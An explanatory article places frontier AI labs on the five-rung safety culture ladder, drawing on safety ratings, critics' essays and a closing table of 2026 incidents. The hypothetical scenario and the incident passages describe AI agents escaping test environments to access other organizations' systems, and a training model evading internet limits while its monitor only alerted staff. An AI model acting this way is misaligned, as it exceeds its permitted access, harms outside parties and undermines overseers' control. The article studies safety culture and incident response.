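# Where frontier AI developers stand on the safety culture ladder

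## What the safety culture ladder is and what each rung looks like in an AI company

The safety culture ladder is a five-stage scale that describes how an organization treats safety. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. Managers at a pathological company see safety as an obstacle, while at a generative company safety is part of everyone's job. Psychologists developed the scale with the oil and gas industry around 2000, and engineering and energy companies now use it to assess themselves and their suppliers.

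People who study artificial intelligence have begun to ask where frontier developers stand on the same scale. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The labs discussed most often are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta, which owns Facebook. Writers seldom place a lab on a rung; more often they describe what it did and leave readers to infer the rung.

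Safety culture means the shared habits, priorities and attitudes that determine how an organization treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory group on nuclear safety introduced the term in 1986, in its report on the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). In *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), the group defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, that gives nuclear plant safety issues overriding priority, so that they "receive the attention warranted by their significance". *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (IAEA, 2002) repeats this definition. Later versions of the definition drop the reference to nuclear plants.

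Nearly any company gives safety some attention, but making it an "overriding priority" is harder, because safety must then come first even when it conflicts with a launch date or a budget. Attitudes are also hard to observe. IAEA's *Culture for Safety* treats visible behavior as the surface of a culture, from which an investigator must infer the assumptions that people share.

### From three types to five rungs

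The ladder began with Ron Westrum, an American sociologist who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare. He sorted organizations into three types by how they handle unwelcome news. In a pathological organization, people hide information, punish whoever brings it, and cover up failures. In a bureaucratic one, they tolerate the messenger but may ignore the message, because each department protects its own interests, and they respond to failure with fairness and mercy. In a generative one, they look for information, train people to bring it, and investigate failures. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, guidance from a research program on software teams, applies the typology to software organizations, which closely resemble AI labs.

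Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University who worked with Shell, and his colleagues added a reactive stage below the bureaucratic type, which became the calculative rung, and a proactive stage above it. Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Hudson published the five-level framework in 2006, drawing on interviews in the oil industry. Hudson had presented an earlier version in *Safety Culture*, a paper he gave at a workshop in Siena in 1999. This version is a large grid with a column for each rung and rows for communication, attitudes, the standing of the safety department, management behavior and conduct at the workplace. Hudson reported that the grid was a reliable test for telling the cultures apart. *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity* (Hudson, Parker and Lawrie, 2006) then checked the framework against employees' perceptions.

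Hudson thinks that organizations have to climb the rungs in order. He argues that a company cannot go straight from reactive to proactive, because a proactive culture relies on systems that companies build at the calculative stage. Sliding back is easier, and he names success as a common cause. When accidents fall, managers conclude that they have solved the problem and cut the effort that brought the accidents down.

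The IAEA has its own three-stage scale, which does not line up neatly with Hudson's. In the first stage, an organization complies with outside rules. In the second, it pursues safety goals it has set for itself, and in the third, everyone takes part in continuous improvement. The scale has no stage for an organization that does not care about safety. The IAEA also warns that the stages blur into one another in practice, which is equally true of the ladder.

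### What sets safety action going

One way to tell the rungs apart is by what prompts a company to act on safety: harm, a rule or measurement, or a search for weaknesses. Hudson does not frame the rungs this way, but his descriptions support the distinction. They come from the oil and gas industry, so applying them to AI companies takes interpretation.

On the pathological rung, a company acts on safety only because it fears getting caught. In Hudson's grid, nobody is informed, the company collects only the data the law requires, and managers deny that anything is wrong. At an AI lab on this rung, bad test results would never leave the team that produced them, and people who raised concerns would lose their standing or their jobs.

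A reactive company turns its attention to safety after something has gone wrong. Hudson's *Safety Management and Safety Culture* gives its motto as "we do a lot every time we have an accident". Staff rewrite procedures to prevent a repeat of the last accident. Managers trace failures to individuals and hold the workforce responsible, but without the blaming and punishing that Hudson's grid lists under pathological. A reactive AI company adds a safeguard after a public failure, designs it narrowly around that failure, and then returns to other work.

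A company on the calculative rung acts when a rule or a measurement prompts it to. It has a management system, risk calculations, targets and a safety department that produces many graphs, and it may have an impressive safety record. According to Hudson's grid, it also has many procedures but few checks on whether anyone uses them, passes information up but little back down, and believes it is doing well despite evidence to the contrary. Staff think their managers are obsessed with safety but do not quite mean it. A calculative AI lab would run a fixed set of tests on each model, compare the scores with limits set in advance, and have a committee sign the result.

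A proactive company looks for weaknesses and acts on what it finds. Managers go out and ask about them, staff rewrite their own procedures, and money for improvements is sometimes available before an accident. Safety takes priority over production, which Hudson says leads to incompatible goals, and supervisors still run the safety effort and worry about the statistics. A lab on this rung would pay people to try to defeat its safeguards before a release and would change its plans based on what they found.

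At the generative level, the whole workforce has the job of finding systematic failures, and management has the job of fixing them. Hudson describes a "chronic unease" in which nobody is reassured by a long run without accidents. He equates this rung with high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In Hudson's grid, a generative company has a small safety department because the rest of the company does the work. A large safety team shows that an AI lab spends money on safety, but not that the lab has reached the top rung.

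Legal compliance alone places a company low on the ladder, though sources differ on the exact rung. The Energy Institute's *HSE 205 Understanding your HSE culture (version 5)* (2021), an assessment tool built on the ladder, puts companies that only comply with regulation on the pathological rung, while Hudson's grid lists meeting legal requirements under reactive.

The reactive and calculative stages partly overlap. Hudson calls the calculative stage reactive in one respect, since it uses past experience to decide future behavior. For example, a lab may set a limit for some danger only after that danger has hurt someone. If a test score later stops a launch before anyone is harmed, that decision is calculative because a measurement triggered it, even if past harm prompted the limit.

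A lab's statements of principle are poor evidence of which rung it is on. Hudson observes that organizations above the pathological rung have nearly the same values but differ in what they believe and how they work. So a lab that declares that safety comes first could be on any of the four higher rungs, or on the pathological rung if the declaration is insincere.

### One event, five companies

Suppose a lab is testing an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The test environment is meant to be closed, with a list of systems the agent may use, but somebody has left a network connection open by mistake. The agent goes through it, logs in to another company's machine, reads a list of files and carries on with its task. It doesn't copy or damage anything. An engineer finds a record of the access in the logs the next morning.

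The event is invented and deliberately involves no harm. Every company above the pathological rung acts once people have been harmed, so a harmful accident would hide the differences between the rungs.

| Rung | First day | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | The engineer tells her manager, who tells her to forget it. The test goes on. | Nobody writes the event down. The other company hears nothing. The engineer learns to keep quiet. | Nothing changes. If the story gets out, the company denies it and hunts for the leaker. |
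| Reactive | The team closes the connection and restarts the test. | No harm followed, so managers regard the matter as finished. If they discuss it, they ask who set up the network wrongly. | Similar connections stay open elsewhere. A later breach that does harm sets off a rush of new rules. |
| Calculative | The engineer fills in the standard form. A severity scale puts the event in the lowest class, because no harm followed. | A committee reviews the form, adds a line to the checklist for future tests and closes the case on time. | The event appears in the annual statistics. Every team completes the checklist, and nobody finds out whether it would stop another agent. |
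| Proactive | The safety team suspends tests of this type and informs the other company. | The team searches old logs for similar cases and has colleagues try to break out of the lab's other test environments. | The lab rebuilds the environments that failed. A launch slips, after an argument with the product managers. |
| Generative | The engineer stops the test on her own authority and posts the finding where all staff can read it. | Teams throughout the company look for the same weakness in their own work, and managers pay for the repairs. The lab tells its rivals what it found. | No further escape occurs, and staff do not take that as proof of safety. A junior employee's next warning holds up a senior manager's project. |

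Four of the five companies do something sensible on the first day, so an observer who saw only that day could rule out little beyond the pathological rung. By the end of the month, the reactive and calculative companies differ visibly, because the calculative one has acted without any harm to prompt it. However, it has only added one line to a checklist in response to the event. The proactive company treats the same event as a clue to weaknesses in other tests. The incident prompted only its first day's work, and the following month's work came from its own search for those weaknesses, though a hasty observer might call the company reactive because its response followed an incident.

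Real companies will rarely fit a single rung. The IAEA notes that some parts of an organization can be ahead of others, so a lab's security team might be proactive while a product team is reactive.

The ladder also fits AI less well than oil because the people who can report a hazard are less likely to be the ones in danger. On a drilling rig, the people who report a hazard are often the people it would kill, and Hudson's framework includes how well those at personal risk understand their danger. In the example, the agent poses a particular risk to the other company but not to the engineer. Staff in a lab presumably have less personal reason to speak up, so an upper-rung culture there has to depend more on concern for outsiders.

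### Procedures and culture

Much of what a lab publishes about safety describes its procedures. The main document is the frontier safety framework, a company's policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs specified safeguards.

A detailed framework is a sign of mature risk management, because it means someone has listed the dangers, decided how to measure them and written down who must do what. Culture has to be judged separately, by whether people follow the framework when doing so means giving something up, and by how they deal with dangers it leaves out.

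After an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, in 1974, petrochemical companies had to present safety cases, documents arguing that their plants were safe. Hudson recalls that most of these documents went unused once they were written. Auditors counted fire extinguishers to check that plants had as many as the law required. Both the documents and the counts gave only indirect evidence that a plant was safe.

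The IAEA finds the same gap in the nuclear industry between excellent procedures on paper and procedures that staff understand and apply. It says the gap widens when workers who see no point in a minor rule start to work around it. The habit spreads, and in time even the vital rules lose their authority. One question the IAEA suggests to managers is whether people still follow procedures without shortcuts when maintenance is behind schedule. An AI lab could ask almost the same question about a launch that is behind schedule.

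Procedures are still necessary. Hudson says safety culture can arise only where the technical steps and procedures are already in place and working, and the IAEA tells organizations aiming for its third stage to keep up their rules and engineering. A serious framework is therefore one precondition for a lab to reach the upper rungs.

Hudson's experience at Shell suggests a sharper test of the beliefs behind a safety system. While the company was designing its safety management, some people argued that good enough controls would make recovery plans unnecessary. Hudson thought this belief was dangerous because controls do fail, and he came to see it as a sign of a culture that was calculative at best. The equivalent test for an AI lab is whether its staff have planned and practiced for a safeguard failing.

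*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators evidence that their risks are acceptably low. Its list of organizational evidence includes safety culture as a separate item from information security practices and emergency response capacity.

### How assessors place an organization

In industries that already use the ladder, staff do much of the placing themselves. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, supplies a score sheet and facilitator material with *Understanding your HSE culture* (2018), an earlier edition of its tool for health, safety and environment (HSE). Small groups of employees meet in a workshop, compare the descriptions of the five levels with their own workplace, and argue about which one fits. The Energy Institute's *Understanding Your Culture online survey* gathers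 the answers beforehand and splits them by location and team, so the workshop can focus on discussion. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, took a related approach using a questionnaire. Its *Safety Culture* bases its model on research in which every nuclear licensee in Great Britain took part.

Certification is the more formal method. NEN, the Dutch standards body, runs a scheme with five numbered steps, the third of which is the calculative step. NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual 5.0* (2023) includes a table of required audit days and a section on unannounced workplace visits. The German edition, NEN's *Handbuch zur Safety Culture Ladder 5.0* (2023), requires two auditors for every audit and places any company that fails to reach step 2 on step 1. According to *Safety Culture Ladder*, a client guide from the certification company Kiwa, auditors may not combine this audit with an ordinary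 check of a management system, so the scheme's own rules separate culture from procedures.

Witteveen+Bos' *Certification Safety Culture Ladder extended* (2020) reports that auditors interviewed 42 staff at the Dutch engineering firm for a step 3 certificate. The certificate covered thirteen named business lines, three groups and one project rather than the whole firm.

Assessors have good reason to talk to so many people. The US National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* reviews research which found that senior executives consistently see a stronger safety culture in their organization than middle managers and front-line employees do. It adds that the exploration and production sides of one oil company may approach risk differently, and that engineers may have more in common with engineers at other firms than with the operators at their own.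 A placement that relied on interviews with a chief executive would probably be too high and would miss these differences.

Even with access, the method has weaknesses. *Ladder tegen het licht* (Boer, 2021) reports that clients increasingly exclude suppliers who fall below a minimum step, which gives a company with contracts at stake a strong reason to prepare its staff for the auditors' questions. A high rung also doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. *Safety Culture* (Bisbey et al., 2019) describes the link found between safety culture and safety outcomes as largely inconsistent. A rung is better evidence of how an organization is likely to behave under pressure than of how many accidents it will have.

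Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors of AI labs to have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as the models. They count safety culture among the features of a company that change slowly, which auditors should examine in depth at intervals, while software continuously monitors those that change quickly. They found that, as of January 2026, most outside assessments of AI companies still relied on public information and publicly available products.

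## Who rates the labs and what their scores measure

Explicit placements of AI labs on the safety culture ladder are rare. A few appear in machine-compiled wikis, but they are unsigned, so they aren't evidence of what any expert thinks. Perhaps no named author has argued for a placement yet. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post that introduces a preprint on the subject, warns more generally that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people don't care about safety, as when car companies cheat on emissions tests.

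Words from the ladder also appear in assessments of labs, where they are easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Z.ai, a Chinese developer, an overall grade of D- but credits it with "some proactive safety research built into products". "Proactive" has its everyday meaning there and does not refer to the rung of that name.

Anyone comparing the labs' safety cultures therefore has to use ratings built for other purposes. The Index grades companies on their safety practices in general. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores what companies commit to in their frontier safety frameworks.

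### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance & Accountability, and Information Sharing. The grades are based on evidence that the institute's staff collected up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey sent to each company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

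Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their field. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The experts judged against absolute standards, so every company could have earned an A. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

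Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28, which the institute lists as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C fits the table's other grades better, since a C+ is worth 2.3. Google DeepMind got a C (2.01), Meta a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each (0.88 and 0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. In Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade was a D+.

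SaferAI's rating is narrower and more mechanical. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where developers had promised to write them. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions, which are risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A company scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that its framework does not mention the matter. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher first scored governance and another scored the other three dimensions, then two colleagues checked all the scores for consistency.

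Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had written down for each criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. They suggest this is because labs could copy governance from banking or nuclear power but have not done so, whereas some of the methods for analyzing AI risk may still have to be invented.

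Only five companies appear in both ratings.

| Lab | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, governance | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 34% | 63% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 33% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 21% | 3% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% | 58% |

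The labs rank in nearly the same order in the overall columns. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI for its Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI also has a potential conflict of interest because it helped G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

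The only difference in order is that Meta scores a point higher than Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to wording. Meta's framework commits more firmly to modeling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta's higher score is therefore little evidence of which company is more careful.

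The SaferAI scores are also getting old. They apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the framework xAI released in August 2025. The paper cites announcements from April 2025 for OpenAI and February 2025 for Meta. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced with version 3 in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

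Two older scorecards are now mainly of historical interest. SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, covered everything a company had published, including research papers. SaferAI later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because the broader scope favored companies that publish more. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. He last updated it in September 2025.

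### How much of each score is about culture

Only one of the Index's 37 indicators, "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", is mainly about culture. It covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, based on how leaders behave, what outsiders have found and what happened in past cases. It is one of four indicators in the governance domain. Another indicator, "Risk Governance", lists a safety-oriented culture alongside risk ownership, independent oversight and disclosure. Culture has no fixed share of the grade because reviewers choose their own weights. If a reviewer weighted everything equally, culture would account for about 5% of a company's overall result.

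The reporting indicator is still the most useful part of the Index for readers interested in the ladder, because the reviewers could compare it with two other indicators that cover written whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and had done so after press reports about restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticizing the company. By 2026 Anthropic had published its full policy too. But the reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They most strongly criticized Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The Future of Life Institute's advice that Meta "align culture with policy" is the closest the Index comes to judging a single lab's culture.

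The Meta case is a single public dispute, too little evidence to place the whole company on the pathological rung. Westrum and Hudson were interested in how managers receive ordinary reports, which rarely reach the press.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The lack of reports could mean that nobody retaliates, as in a generative company, or that nobody dares to complain, as in a pathological one. Auditors with inside access could ask the staff, but the reviewers had to work from documents. The institute concedes that its approach "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

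Stelling and colleagues score culture under its own heading, with three criteria: tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. Together these make up 10% of the governance dimension, which also covers matters such as risk officers and audits. That is 2.5% of the overall score, but even this small share can matter when scores are close. Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI on culture is worth about one point overall, which is roughly its whole lead.

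The culture scores range from Anthropic's 63% to Meta's 3%, with xAI second at 58% and G42 third at 47%. The reasons for the scores are more informative than the totals. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75%. Stelling and colleagues give one reason for this in their main governance findings, a line in NVIDIA's framework about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers". Their fuller discussion adds that NVIDIA describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. The drills are the better evidence by Hudson's test of planning for failure, but the framework can't confirm that any have taken place. Anthropic got 50% on the same criterion for mandatory training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

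The speak-up scores are better supported because the commitments are specific. Anthropic earned 90% for promising that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it, that reports about that executive could go to the board, and that the company would protect people who reported from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that might discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. A former employee could show that Anthropic had broken one of these promises, but NVIDIA's commitment to embed risk-aware practices is too vague for anyone to show a breach.

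OpenAI scored 25% on speaking up, although it is one of the two companies that the Future of Life Institute credits with publishing a whistleblower policy. Stelling and colleagues marked it down because its framework contains no commitment against retaliation. They did not read other company documents, so a lab can lose points for a commitment it has made elsewhere.

The criterion that best matches the proactive rung, which is not one of the three on culture, is whether a company commits to searching each model before release for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on it, and none scored above 10%. Meta did better on looking for new risks after release, with 63%. Most of the other criteria concern thresholds, measurements, safeguards and reporting lines, which are characteristic of the calculative rung.

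### Why a company might object to its score

Some low scores reflect a disagreement about which risks matter. Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's study, leaves radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework. It argues that research on these dangers is methodologically immature and often doesn't explain clearly how the harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues graded companies on how well they justify such exclusions, and gave Cohere 10%.

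Mistral, the French developer that finished last in the Index, seems to reject more of the premise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Mistral also did not answer the survey and has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. A company that considers catastrophic risk exaggerated will do badly in Existential Safety, a sixth of the overall grade, even if its engineers can freely report ordinary faults. It could reasonably say that such a grade measures its opinions, but a company that has ruled out a danger is unlikely to look for it, and looking for dangers separates the upper rungs of the ladder from the lower ones.

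One indicator records little more than a policy position. It tracks whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A lab could decline to sign and still have a healthy safety culture.

Chinese companies could make a different complaint. In its 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. It still gave Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek failing grades. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain, which helps make the scoring fairer but adds no evidence of how people inside those companies treat bad news.

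The law may also lower scores. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove firm promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but reasonably answer that frameworks are meant to create this kind of accountability. Still, a lab could lose points for an edit that changed nothing about how its engineers work, which is a problem for readers who use the scores to judge culture.

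### Turning two ratings into a rung

xAI is a good company to try this on, because its ratings pull in different directions. Suppose a reader divides each scale into five equal bands and assigns the rungs to them in order.

| Rating of xAI | Result | Rung, using five equal bands |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | 0.65 out of 4.3 | Pathological |
| Stelling and colleagues, overall | 16% | Pathological |
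| Stelling and colleagues, culture | 58% | Calculative |
| Stelling and colleagues, speak-up culture | 75% | Proactive |

xAI's two overall results, 15% and 16% of the maximum, both suggest that it is pathological, but their agreement doesn't settle its place on the ladder. The culture score, which ought to be more relevant, puts the company two rungs higher, and the speak-up score puts it three rungs higher.

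Nothing supports the equal bands. Hudson's rungs describe different ways of behaving, and neither rater designed a scale with them in mind. Many of SaferAI's criteria are about procedures, so a reader could just as reasonably place a perfect overall score at the top of the calculative rung, in which case no overall score could show that a lab was proactive.

The answer also depends on whether a promise counts as conduct. xAI earned its 75% with a written commitment to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. If it keeps that commitment, an engineer who reports bad news has better protection there than at many rivals. But Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them.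 That lapse makes the company's other promises harder to trust, though it concerned disclosure and does not prove that xAI would retaliate against anyone.

xAI did not answer the survey for this edition, though it had for earlier ones. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, so the missing answers may have contributed to its F for governance. A reader who takes the non-response as concealment will lean toward the pathological rung, while one who treats it as missing data will give the F much less weight. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. The culture score is also based on a text from August 2025, while the F is based on evidence gathered up to June 2026.

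The findings behind the scores are more helpful than the scores for placing a company on the ladder. The institute's reviewers found no procedure that connects a breach of xAI's capability thresholds to a decision about releasing the model, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% for its protocols on such decisions. If measurements prompt no action at xAI, it has not shown that it has reached the calculative rung. Neither rater draws this inference from the ratings, and it doesn't settle whether xAI is reactive or pathological, which depends on what the company does after something goes wrong.

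## The case that the labs are reactive, judged by how they handled incidents

In 2026, AI agents built by several labs got into other organizations' computer systems. Unlike the ratings, these incidents show outsiders what each company did after something went wrong. Several critics, some of them former employees, see companies that fix each failure after it happens and then return to their old pace. The critics don't use the safety culture ladder, but a reader can infer that this behavior belongs on its reactive rung. None of the incidents below involved xAI, so they cannot show whether that company is reactive or pathological.

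### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He explained his resignation in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

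Robinson criticizes OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment," in which the company releases a model, looks for problems as people use it, and improves the safeguards in response. He thinks this practice made OpenAI successful, but he calls it trial and error. He argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In an interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he acknowledges that it worked well for chatbots, but he thinks agents are different because they act in the world.

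Robinson's main evidence is two failures at OpenAI. In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then improved its controls, but in September the controls failed again when a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model off automatically but only alerted staff, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Robinson doesn't think OpenAI is unusual. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* quotes him blaming such mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

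In the Chinese translation of the essay, HK01's *OpenAI安全主管請辭 狠批公司試錯文化 籲如機場般管理AI企業*, Robinson cites Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that the rapid growth of AI capabilities could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. If so, Robinson argues, a lab may not get a second attempt, so it has to come much closer to perfection on the first.

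He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. In the interview, he describes an airline mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight is still safe because other checks keep that error from causing a crash. He says AI labs have far fewer such layers and that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague who had worked on airplane safety or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* lists two changes he calls urgent. He wants labs to draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and he wants scientists to find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching before labs build much more capable systems.

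Robinson's description of OpenAI closely fits the reactive rung, though he does not assign the company a rung himself. He rules out the pathological rung by saying that his former colleagues work hard and try to make good choices. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, the reporter writes that he accuses the company of a "reactive approach to safety", but "reactive" is the reporter's word and has its everyday meaning.

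Robinson admires high-reliability organizations, which are at the top of the ladder, so he is in effect asking labs to go from the second rung to the fifth. The usual examples of such organizations are nuclear plants and airports. Hiring people from aviation or nuclear power could speed up the climb, but if Hudson is right, the labs would still have to go through the calculative stage.

Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI handles a launch, but less so to judge its engineering. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer and that his team's job was to explain the models to outsiders. His remark about missing colleagues depends on whom he happened to meet in a large company. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff, and he has hired a public relations firm, though he says he alone decided to speak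 out. But he helped write the rules that were supposed to prevent failures like these, so his verdict also reflects on his own work.

### Critics who go further

The complaint about OpenAI is more than two years old. When Jan Leike resigned as its head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike was a technical leader, so his criticism lacks the main weakness of Robinson's. It is also hard to reconcile with Robinson's view that the old approach served OpenAI well until recently.

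Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, agrees with Robinson that OpenAI's safety culture is broken but disputes his claim that the need for outside experts is new. He argues that labs should have prepared for dangerous systems before they had them, and that six months ago they already needed the culture Robinson wants. He also thinks the layers of checks in Robinson's airport would not be safe enough, because they protect against ordinary mistakes and he expects AI systems to be more intelligent than the people checking them.

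Mowshowitz distinguishes between labs. He credits Anthropic with working hard on its safety culture and says the effort shows, especially among technical staff. But he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they consider themselves better at operations than their rivals. His evidence comes from private conversations, so nobody else can check it. If he is right about those people, their complacency is typical of the calculative rung. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, was harsher when he left Anthropic in September, saying that neither was acting responsibly.

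Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. They compare the labs with air traffic control in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. American aviation has about one fatal accident for every twenty million flight hours, and the report on a single accident can run to nearly two hundred pages. They quote a report on a fan blade that broke off in a jet engine. The investigators traced the break to a fatigue crack, matched it to a blade from a 2016 accident, and noted 15 other cracked blades from engines of the same type, which pointed to a weakness in the whole class of engines.

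They also compare NASA's limit for crewed launches, at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, with the 10 to 25 percent chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given for a civilization-scale catastrophe. This is less useful than the comparison with accident reports, because NASA's figure is a requirement for a particular kind of machine, while Amodei's is a personal guess about the future of an industry.

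Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no AI developer is even mildly cautious, which would put the labs below the reactive rung. They do not discuss the incidents of 2026, at least one of which led to the kind of detailed investigation they found missing. They also believe that no organization, however careful, could currently build superhuman AI safely, so in their view climbing the ladder would not solve the problem.

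### What happened in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed or reported it first | When it came out | Who investigated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests | From April | Anthropic reported it | July 30 | Anthropic | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
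| Google's Gemini reportedly compromised three companies | May | The press reported it | About September 19, when Google confirmed it | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents reached a Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | September 10, when the government learned of it | OpenAI, which is searching its records for further cases | OpenAI paused much of the work on its top models in late September, after this and other incidents |
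| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, which disclosed an attack on July 16 | OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20; full reports followed on August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | OpenAI improved its controls and paused some training for two weeks |
| An OpenAI model in training got around internet limits | September 20 | OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff | By September 25 | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused other work on its top models |

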